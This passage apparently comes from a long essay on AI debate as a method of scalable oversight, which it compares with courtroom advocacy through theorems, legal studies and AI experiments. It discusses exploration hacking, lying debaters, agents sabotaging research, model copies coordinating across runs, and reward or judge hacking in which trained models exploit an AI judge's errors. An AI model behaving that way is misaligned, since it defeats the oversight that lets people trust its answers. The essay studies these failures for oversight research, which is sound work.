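People also disagree, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a protocol for this. In their example, a researcher wants to know from published studies whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B disputes this, human raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close to 75%. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how much small changes in people's answers can change the final result. When the conclusion depends on many delicate judgements, *K* is large and the protocol may no longer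 save human effort.

These results require the debaters to write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time. They also assume the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they do not show what happens when those judgements are wrong.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits of a debate the judge has to read, a number they call the debate query complexity. In the ledger example, Alice could write down all 1,023 sums at once. Bob would then point to a wrong sum, and the judge would read only his pointer, the sum and the two numbers added to get it. For a computation made of *m* simple logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log *m* + 3 bits. More generally, they prove that the problems a debate can settle efficiently are those for which the number of bits the judge reads grows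 only with the logarithm of the question's length.

For a question of a million bits, the judge would have to check about 20 by the paper's estimate, which leaves out constant factors. By the paper's formula, if the judge's full check took a trillion gates, the judge would have to check at most 43 bits, which is still very few. But the paper again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The result shows that the judge's part can be small, and leaves open whether a realistic opponent can find the flaw it must point out.

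### Is nonsense cheaper to produce than to refute?

Many people would say that the opposite of the premise is true, because a false claim takes seconds to make and may take an afternoon to refute. The ledger example partly supports them. Alice can invent a total of £501,000 without doing any arithmetic, while Bob has to do about a thousand additions to find where it is wrong.

But training rewards winning, and Alice has to defend her total to win. In ordinary life, people who refute nonsense are often unpaid, the speaker can change the subject, and the audience may leave early. In a debate, the opponent is rewarded for refuting. Irving and colleagues also propose that a debater should lose if it switches arguments. They want one exposed flaw to be enough for a loss, even if the opponent has left other arguments unanswered, so a liar who makes twenty weak arguments gives its opponent twenty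 chances to win. Irving and colleagues concede that people may find this rule unnatural, and may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a weaker one was misleading.

The 2023 protocols also limit the work of refuting a lie to little more than the work of doing the task. Refutation can therefore be feasible even if it takes far more work than inventing the lie.

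The objection is harder to answer when nobody can set such a limit. Li and colleagues note that finding the flaw in an argument may take far more computation than writing the argument. If neither debater can find the faulty step, the argument is called obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to prevent such arguments with a different protocol.

Li and colleagues propose a protocol in which Bob can win without knowing where the flaw in Alice's argument is. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. These make up at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, which gives Bob at least a one-in-four chance of catching her if he picks one of the papers she relies on at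 random.

If each paper's support is itself a claim that needs breaking down, Bob's chances of catching her at each level multiply together. With three levels, he catches her in at least one debate out of 64, so 300 repetitions would have about a 99% chance of exposing her. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every branch would instead take about 970,000 checks.

Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her. A single wrongly counted paper could then reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to individual errors in the evidence. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that, if human judgement is a black box, no protocol can achieve this with substantially fewer checks.

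The drawback is that some true claims become hard to defend. One false line can ruin a mathematical proof, so a debater that presents a correct proof as a list of a thousand essential lines could lose because its argument is too sensitive to an error in any one of them. A claim about the exact total of a ledger has the same problem, since one wrong entry can change the total.

### From winning debates to an honest system

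Even if an opponent can feasibly refute every lie, training still has to produce a model that answers truthfully. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, although it is "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE theorem that people could supervise models that solve such hard problems.

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set out what a developer would have to show. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. They define honesty as giving correct answers. Their argument needs four claims to hold:

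1. **The model plays the debate game almost as well as possible.** Strong debaters must be able to run on realistic computing power, and training must find them. The model must also not hold back by avoiding strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to rule this out reliably.
2. **Good play leads to mostly correct answers.** The single path that the debaters take must give nearly the same result as a full examination of every argument, and that result must usually be true. This fails if obfuscated arguments win, if human judges make systematic errors, or if the model that imitates those judges does so badly. Small changes in the probabilities must not change the result either.
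3. **The model stays honest in use.** Debates and training continue after deployment, so that the model has the same incentives as before.
4. **The setting can tolerate some errors.** Serious harm must require more bad actions than the model is likely to get away with.

Irving and colleagues describe another way the first claim could fail. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

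The third claim is a change from the 2018 proposal, in which the developer could stop running debates once training was over. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also run debates, without human judges, while people are using the system, and trust A's answer only if B has not pointed out a flaw.

To illustrate the fourth claim, suppose the agent errs in one action out of 1,000 and takes 2,000 actions per run. It will make about two errors per run, which may be tolerable if sabotage would require twenty errors. The developer resets the data centre after each run so that errors don't build up, but copies of the same model might still find a way to coordinate across runs. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

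Correct answers can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate may verify the right proposition even though a debater has framed true evidence to influence how the judge interprets it. For example, a debater could give the correct date of the signature and support it with genuine quotations that make the buyer look dishonest about something else.

### How the premise differs from the lawyers' argument

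Lawyers defend the adversary system with claims about how people behave, such as that a lone official makes up his mind too early or that a party with money at stake searches harder. The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play, so it does not predict how real debaters will behave. If Bob misses the one reply that would expose Alice, the theorem does not guarantee that the honest debater wins. Irving and colleagues also warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, just as a better lawyer may win with a worse case. The lawyers' argument supports a weaker conclusion, but it does not depend on perfect play, since even a mediocre lawyer helps the court by showing the jury the subject line of the e-mail.

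The debaters halve the ledger until they reach an invoice that the judge can read. A trial often depends instead on testimony that the jurors can't check for themselves, however many questions the lawyers ask. When the office manager says that she watched the director sign, cross-examination may expose a contradiction, but the jurors still have to decide whether to believe her.

Jurors weigh the evidence as a whole, so if a witness misremembers the day of the week, the date on a signed document still counts. Irving and colleagues recognise that letting one flaw decide the debate suits such cases badly. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. Many questions for an AI system, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, also depend more on weighing all the evidence than on checking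 each item for errors.

Both arguments need a decision-maker who recognises a good refutation. The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit the method in practice, but they do not know whether people are above it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes two error rates in its guarantees: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. A judge with even a 2% chance of a slip at each of the eleven checks in the ledger would make at least one slip in about 20% of debates.

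AI judges do not always benefit from hearing a debate. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Developers can at least measure an AI judge's errors by testing it on questions with known answers, whereas a court seldom finds out afterwards whether its findings were correct.

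## What have studies found about adversarial legal procedure?

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Damaska argued that researchers can hardly measure the accuracy of real trials, partly because they have no record of the truth to check verdicts against. If a jury finds that the director signed on 26 February, for example, nobody can look up the true date. If they could, the buyer and the supplier would probably have settled. Researchers can still look for signs of error in court records, or stage trials about events whose details they already know.

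Damaska also pointed out that only part of a verdict can be true or false in the ordinary sense. A court can be right or wrong about how fast a car was going. Whether that speed was careless is an evaluation against a legal standard, and calling that evaluation correct means only that it fits the law.

### Signs of error in real cases

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. In *The American Jury* (1966), which covers 3,576 criminal trials, judge and jury agreed about 78% of the time. In 19% of cases the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the jury convicted someone the judge would have acquitted. If the only question is whether the defendant did it, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each disagreement, so their two error rates add up to at least 22%.

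The true error rates could be much higher, because judge and jury heard the same lawyers and witnesses. If neither lawyer calls a witness who knows something important, both judge and jury will miss it. Some of their disagreement may only mean that juries want stronger proof than judges do.

Exonerations are a more direct sign of error. In *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) examined 7,482 death sentences that American courts passed between 1973 and 2004. The defendants included 117 (1.6%) who had been exonerated. This understates the errors, because lawyers and courts examine a case most closely while the prisoner faces execution. Most prisoners eventually leave death row for a life sentence, and few people keep looking for errors after that. Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which estimates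 how often something happens when researchers can observe people for only part of the time. They estimated that at least 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution indefinitely.

Adversarial trials therefore convict innocent people even in the gravest cases. But the estimate leaves out guilty defendants who went free, and death sentences are a small and unusual group of cases. Neither this estimate nor judge-jury agreement can isolate what the advocates contributed, because nobody has an investigating magistrate decide the same cases for comparison, and a false conviction may begin with a mistaken eyewitness before any lawyer is involved.

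*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used a natural experiment in Philadelphia, where one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer received a public defender, effectively at random, and the court appointed private lawyers for the rest. Compared with the appointed lawyers' clients, the public defenders' clients had a 19% lower murder conviction rate, were 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and had a 24% shorter expected time in prison. The appointed lawyers were poorly paid and worked largely alone, while the public defenders worked in teams.

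Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups were about equally guilty. If 60 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers were convicted of murder, a rate 19% lower would be about 49, so at least 11 in 100 would have had a different result with the other kind of lawyer. The comparison can't show whether the better lawyers helped innocent clients or guilty ones, and some of the difference may come from plea bargains, which no jury decides. Even so, the comparison is good evidence for Jerome Frank's complaint that the outcome depends on what a party's lawyer can afford to do.

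### Who searches, and what reaches the judge

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested the claim that partisans search harder for evidence. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in an invented case about two friends, Adams and Zemp, who quarrelled in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down, Adams stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the issue was whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence.

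Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. The experimenters told half the students that their pay depended partly on winning for a client, and told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also fixed the share of facts that favoured each student's side. The table shows the average number of facts students bought when they and their opponent had the same instructions.

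| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Partisan against partisan | Neutral against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisan attorneys searched significantly harder than neutral attorneys only when the facts were going against them. When their case was balanced or favourable, they stopped searching at about the same point as neutral attorneys.

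The weaker side's extra searching made the evidence look more evenly split than it was. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, whereas neutral attorneys passed on roughly the mixture they had found. When the facts split 25–75, a pair of partisans presented them as about 36–64. This roughly matches what the number of facts each side found would predict. About 7 of the weaker side's 27.5 facts would have helped its case, as would about 13 of the stronger side's 17, so the weaker side would have supplied about 7 of the 20 facts that reached the judge. If both sides had searched equally hard, their one-sided selections would have cancelled out and left a 25–75 split, as in Froeb and Kobayashi's model.

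Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this tilt towards the weaker side, because the first facts that turn up may be unrepresentative. Suppose the early facts split 25–75 and the judge hears a 36–64 split. That is eleven points closer to the truth if the evidence as a whole is evenly balanced, but eleven points further away if 25–75 is the true balance. The experiment could not show which happens more often, because any further facts bought came in the proportion the experimenters had set. Pairs passed on about 18 to 20 different facts to the judge under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between arrangements.

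A partisan attorney who faced a neutral one gained an advantage whatever the facts were, because the neutral attorney's full report did not offset the partisan's one-sided report. An even split in the facts reached the judge as 60–40 in the partisan's favour, and a 75–25 split as 88–12.

In a 1977 review of this research, Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student had only one case to win or lose. An overworked public defender with an unpromising case may negotiate a plea and spend the time on clients with better prospects. That would reverse the finding for the defendants who most need a thorough search.

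Partisans disclosed slightly more damaging evidence when their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues thought that these students were so keen to win that they mistook damaging facts for helpful ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them did tend to disclose more damaging evidence. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues more broadly that playing a partisan role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence and what they believe about their own case. Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that the students were being prudent. A defence lawyer often asks her client about his criminal record before the prosecutor can, because jurors may take it less badly that way. If they are right, having an opponent can improve disclosure even before the opponent speaks.

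An opponent has more difficulty with testimony that a lawyer has altered before the trial. In two studies reported in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980), psychology students played lawyers and witnesses. The witnesses, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, watched a film of a fight. A different student lawyer then interviewed each witness, either as a partisan or as a neutral. When the witnesses testified a week after watching the film, those interviewed by a partisan slanted their accounts towards that lawyer's client. People who judged the fight from the testimony were swayed in the same direction, both in their view of the facts and in whom they held responsible.

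The lawyer's character also affected the testimony. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate people, often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

Damaska had described how such slanting can happen without dishonesty. A witness fills the gaps in her memory with whatever the lawyer seems to expect, and later cannot tell these additions from what she saw. After an hour with the buyer's lawyer, the office manager might sincerely remember the director remarking that the price rise was still days away. The supplier's lawyer can expose a withheld page by producing it, but here he has no document to produce, and the witness is not lying. Sheppard and Vidmar cautioned that real procedure may have safeguards their simulation lacked, but they also expected trained lawyers to influence witnesses more than students did.

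In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) tested disputes in which the party who deserved to lose knew a fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled how the facts came out, and the decision-maker stayed passive until the end. In the inquisitorial version, the decision-maker controlled the inquiry and treated the parties as interested witnesses. When only the undeserving party knew the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When the experimenters gave the deserving party a clue to that fact, the adversarial version did better.

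The experiment supports Milgrom and Roberts's emphasis on the opponent's access to information, and it suggests that an adversarial court without effective discovery loses much of its advantage. Suppose the supplier's clerk recorded the signed contract as received on 27 February, and only the supplier knows of the entry. A buyer who has never heard of the entry won't ask for it, while an official questioning everyone might come across it. If a former employee has mentioned the clerk's register to the buyer, the buyer's lawyer knows what to demand.

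### What the judge does with two sides

Fuller claimed that a second advocate stops the decision-maker from judging too early. *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) tested this claim with a similar tavern fight. The experimenters wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. College students acted as judges. The experimenters first led half the students to expect guilt by reading out other cases in which the defendant had usually acted unlawfully. In the adversary version, one person then read the prosecution's facts and another read the defence's. In the other version, one person read all fifty, still in two groups.

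The number of presenters made no significant difference among students with no prior expectation, but students who expected guilt were significantly more likely to find the defendant guilty after hearing a single presenter. The gap was widest partway through, when students had heard only the facts against the defendant. Students who heard those facts from a prosecutor were less influenced by their expectation of guilt.

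Damaska accepted the findings but denied that they concerned the search for truth. The experimenters gave the students facts to take as true and asked for a legal evaluation, so the students had no evidence to assess. He thought this was closer to hearing closing arguments than to hearing witnesses. The case also had no right answer, so the students who followed their bias may have been correct. The single presenter was also a poor model of both inquisitorial procedure and Fuller's lone official, because nobody in the experiment investigated anything.

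A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should reduce false convictions, but it can increase total errors. If a change in procedure acquits two innocent defendants and five guilty ones whom the old procedure would have convicted, the court makes three more mistakes. A legal system may reasonably accept this loss of accuracy if it considers convicting the innocent worse than acquitting the guilty.

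Diamond and Zeisel suggested that the students discounted the two presenters because they expected partisans to be biased, and trusted the single presenter more because he seemed balanced. If so, having a second advocate protected the students by making them suspicious, and may not have made them any better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

According to Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence*, cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's methods, although John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a famous treatise on evidence, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." Opposing experts do identify the flaws when asked to testify, but their testimony appears to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence without helping them to distinguish good research from bad.

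Two experiments in which the correct answers were known had more encouraging results. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave people multiple-choice mathematics problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem, and won 50 cents if they were right or lost 50 cents if they were wrong. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained if the other participants answered correctly, and the second gained if they answered incorrectly. The other participants heard which answer each expert recommended, but did not know which expert had a reason to mislead them.

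Participants did better than a control group that worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. This was mainly because the two experts sometimes both told the truth, and participants trusted answers that both experts gave. That approach worked only because some experts told the truth when they had a reason to lie. A lawyer, or an AI debater that has learned to maximise its reward, may be less likely to do so.

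Penalties for lying and a threat of verification often made the experts more truthful and improved the decisions further. Small penalties could work as well as large ones within the range that Boudreau and McCubbins tried. They compare the penalties to those for perjury and treat cross-examination as a form of verification.

Another version of the experiment let the experts exchange reasons. The two experts now always recommended different answers and were no more truthful than before, yet people chose better than when they heard two recommendations without reasons. Neither agreement between the experts nor greater honesty can explain this improvement, so it is the clearest support in these experiments for the lawyers' idea that a judge can learn from opposing arguments.

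Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, then asked whom this helps. Their participants' SAT mathematics scores ranged from 450 to a perfect 800. When participants heard only recommendations, those who were weaker at mathematics consistently made worse decisions than those who were stronger. Adding reasons closed this gap, as did adding penalties or a threat of verification. But even with reasons, people did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones, so exchanging arguments made up for a weak judge more reliably than for a difficult question.

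These experiments suit argument unusually well because an advocate can often demonstrate the solution to a mathematics problem in a line or two. An advocate could not demonstrate so briefly whether the office manager is telling the truth.

When the decisive fact never comes out, the judge has to draw conclusions from its absence. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that decision-makers tended to divide the money equally, more so in adversarial hearings than in inquisitorial ones. They did not ask, as Shin's arbitrator does, which party was more likely to have had proof. If one party deserves all of a £40,000 claim, an equal split is always wrong by £20,000. A judge who awarded everything to the party more likely to be right, and picked correctly 60% of the time, would be wrong by only £16,000 on average, though each wrong pick would be off by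 the full £40,000. In Block and Parker's fuller 2004 analysis, the inquisitorial decisions were also more accurate.

### Satisfaction is a different question

Many of the studies cited in favour of the adversary system measured whether participants thought it fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker collected several in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, students took part in a simulated business espionage case, and the experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent. Participants and observers both favoured the adversary procedure. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when choosing among several procedures. Diamond and Zeisel found this impressive because France and Germany do not use it.

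Another of these studies measured the effect of each feature that people liked separately. Participants were more satisfied if there were two attorneys, if their attorney was on their side, and if they had chosen the attorney themselves. Each feature increased their satisfaction by about the same amount. For observers, only the presence of two attorneys increased satisfaction.

Governments have good reason to care whether people think a trial is fair, because people who do may accept losing. But a defendant's satisfaction doesn't show that the verdict was correct, since a guilty defendant can be pleased with a lawyer who gets him acquitted. The evidence that people prefer adversarial procedure also comes from students, and Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether less educated people would be more willing to give a judge control. They also thought the two laboratory procedures differed much more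 than real ones do, since continental lawyers may question witnesses after the judge and some American judges also ask questions.

### How strong is the case for truth-finding?

The experiments give moderate support to the claim that an opponent who knows what to look for and can give reasons helps a judge who would otherwise be guessing. The experiments with hidden facts and mathematics problems support it best, because the researchers knew the right answers. Fuller's argument about early judgement has weaker support, because nobody could say which verdicts were correct in the tavern case. The evidence of harm is at least as strong as the evidence of benefit. Partisan interviews changed what witnesses said about a filmed event, and in Philadelphia the lawyer assigned to a defendant changed the outcome of real murder cases. The experiments do not establish whether the adversary system finds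 the truth more or less often than the inquisitorial system.

Damaska proposed an experiment that would test the two procedures more directly. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a fatal accident caused by a drunken driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and then testify, either to a judge who questioned them himself or to a passive judge while two lawyers examined and cross-examined them. Each judge would write down what had happened, and the researchers would compare his account with the list. Sheppard and Vidmar's study, which used a filmed fight, covered part of this design, but it compared partisan interviewers with neutral ones and had no judge investigate. A full test would need lawyers good at cross-examination and judges good at questioning witnesses, and Damaska expected researchers to have trouble finding both in the same country.

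## What have experiments with AI debate found?

AI researchers can run something close to the experiment Damaska wanted, because they can choose questions whose answers they know. Until 2024 they mostly gave a judge two answers to a question about a story and checked whether the judge picked the right one. Since then they have also tested debate on claims that judges already have opinions about, and on maths and programming problems where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Most importantly, they have begun using debate to train AI systems, as Irving and colleagues intended.

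### Hidden stories, 2022 to 2024

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long stories. Reading one or two rounds of these arguments did not significantly improve other people's answers. These judges could see the story, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, so the debaters had less to tell them.

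Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let each debate run until the judge was ready to decide. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.

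Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, even though consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's claim without a quotation. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

Judges still got about 25 of the debates wrong, and Michael and colleagues examined why. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In a third, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing which side they favored, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. A debate could contain several of these errors, and each figure represents about a dozen debates or fewer.

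Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to make fewer mistakes as they become more skilled. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and no debater can make a judge pay attention. In consultancies, by contrast, the most common problem was that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given, and it lied so poorly that judges could usually spot the lies without an opponent's help. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

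Results with AI debaters improved in 2024. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate beat consultancy when the story was hidden from the judge, and that its advantage grew with the debaters' skill. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, caution that this trend was unclear among debaters at the level of GPT-4, and that consultancy was easy to beat because the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found similar gains on story questions but could not reproduce them on other tasks such as maths, coding and logic.

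Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debaters, which Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had tried in 2023 without making judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen's team had a small model, Llama-3-8B, write pairs of speeches for the same side of a question, and trained it to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

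After training, the model beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher. The training did not reward debaters for making the judge more accurate, so they must have learned some ways of winning that also inform the judge. Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out which part of a debate helps by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. They averaged the results over models at different stages of training.

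| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right or wrong answer at random | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose verdicts are averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side sees the other's opening before its second speech | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points come from hearing a case for each answer, before either side has replied. Debates with one round, in which neither side could respond to the other, led to the same accuracy as debates with two. This casts some doubt on Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because the judge seems to have gained almost nothing from the refutations. Either the debaters refuted badly or the judge made no use of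 what they wrote.

The opponent may have mattered more during training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first. Debaters who did well before the training judge also did well before a different AI judge (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge, and an opponent might have exposed those tricks by giving a better-supported speech.

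### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where judges may have a stake in the answer, unlike readers of an unfamiliar science-fiction story. They recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Each judge talked with either two AI advisers who took opposite sides or a single adviser.

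In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate outperformed the single adviser by 4 to 10%. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained most, up to 15.2% in accuracy on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, who most needed correcting because they had misjudged claims at the outset, gained 4.7%. Unlike the tavern experiment on prior expectations, this one had correct answers against which to check the judges.

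Rahman and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges. Ordinary AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5%.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Developers often want to supervise work, such as computer programs, that a judge can read but cannot easily check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this case. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is right. The difference in ability was large on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%.

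Neither side has to defend something it considers false. The consultant in the comparison also argues for its own solution, so it is a less artificial baseline than a consultant that the experimenter orders to lie half the time.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything when 60% of solutions are right has an accuracy of 60%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution. In a post from June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths problems and gave these scores:

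| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution alone | Full consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
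| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first critique. In the pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge did better on maths after a debate than after a consultancy, but no better than when it read the solution alone. The consultant's defence had lowered the judge's score, and the debate only avoided that drop. In four of the eight rows, a critique raised the score well above the score for the solution alone.

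Some of the gains also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from 14 points to about 7 but remained statistically significant.

Judges erred mainly by accepting wrong solutions, and a consultant made this worse by making every solution sound better. In the three code and puzzle pairings where debate helped, it reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. Accepting a wrong solution does more harm in training because it teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

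*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of summarising it. The strong model judged solutions better than it wrote them in every pairing, including those where debate failed, so that advantage is not enough by itself.

On code, the gpt-oss and small Qwen critics were about as accurate as their judges, so the judges had nothing to gain from them. These judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in 16 to 31% with one. The two conditions fit the results of the five pairings on code and puzzles, but five are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the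 same two pairings.

Even judges that benefit from a critic may rely on it too much. When the critic was right about a program, the larger Qwen judge caught 87.5% of the cases it should have caught (its recall). When the critic was wrong, the judge caught 46.6%. Elasky and colleagues note that the problems critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but they also suspect that the judges largely accept the critic's verdict without checking it.

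A commenter on their post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate, because consultancy tilts judges towards accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, in which debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is just "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate is not adversarial. This second objection is more serious, because a judge who follows an honest critic does well, but training the critic on the verdict gives it an incentive to object to correct solutions too.

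### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. When the scorer is a judge, it is called judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied judge hacking with no opposing debater by training very small models to solve school maths problems, using an AI judge's verdict as the reward. In one answer that a judge accepted, every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

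Over 150 training steps, the share of answers that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not fall.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They used competition-style maths problems, and kept the known answers for measuring results. Debate training went as follows:

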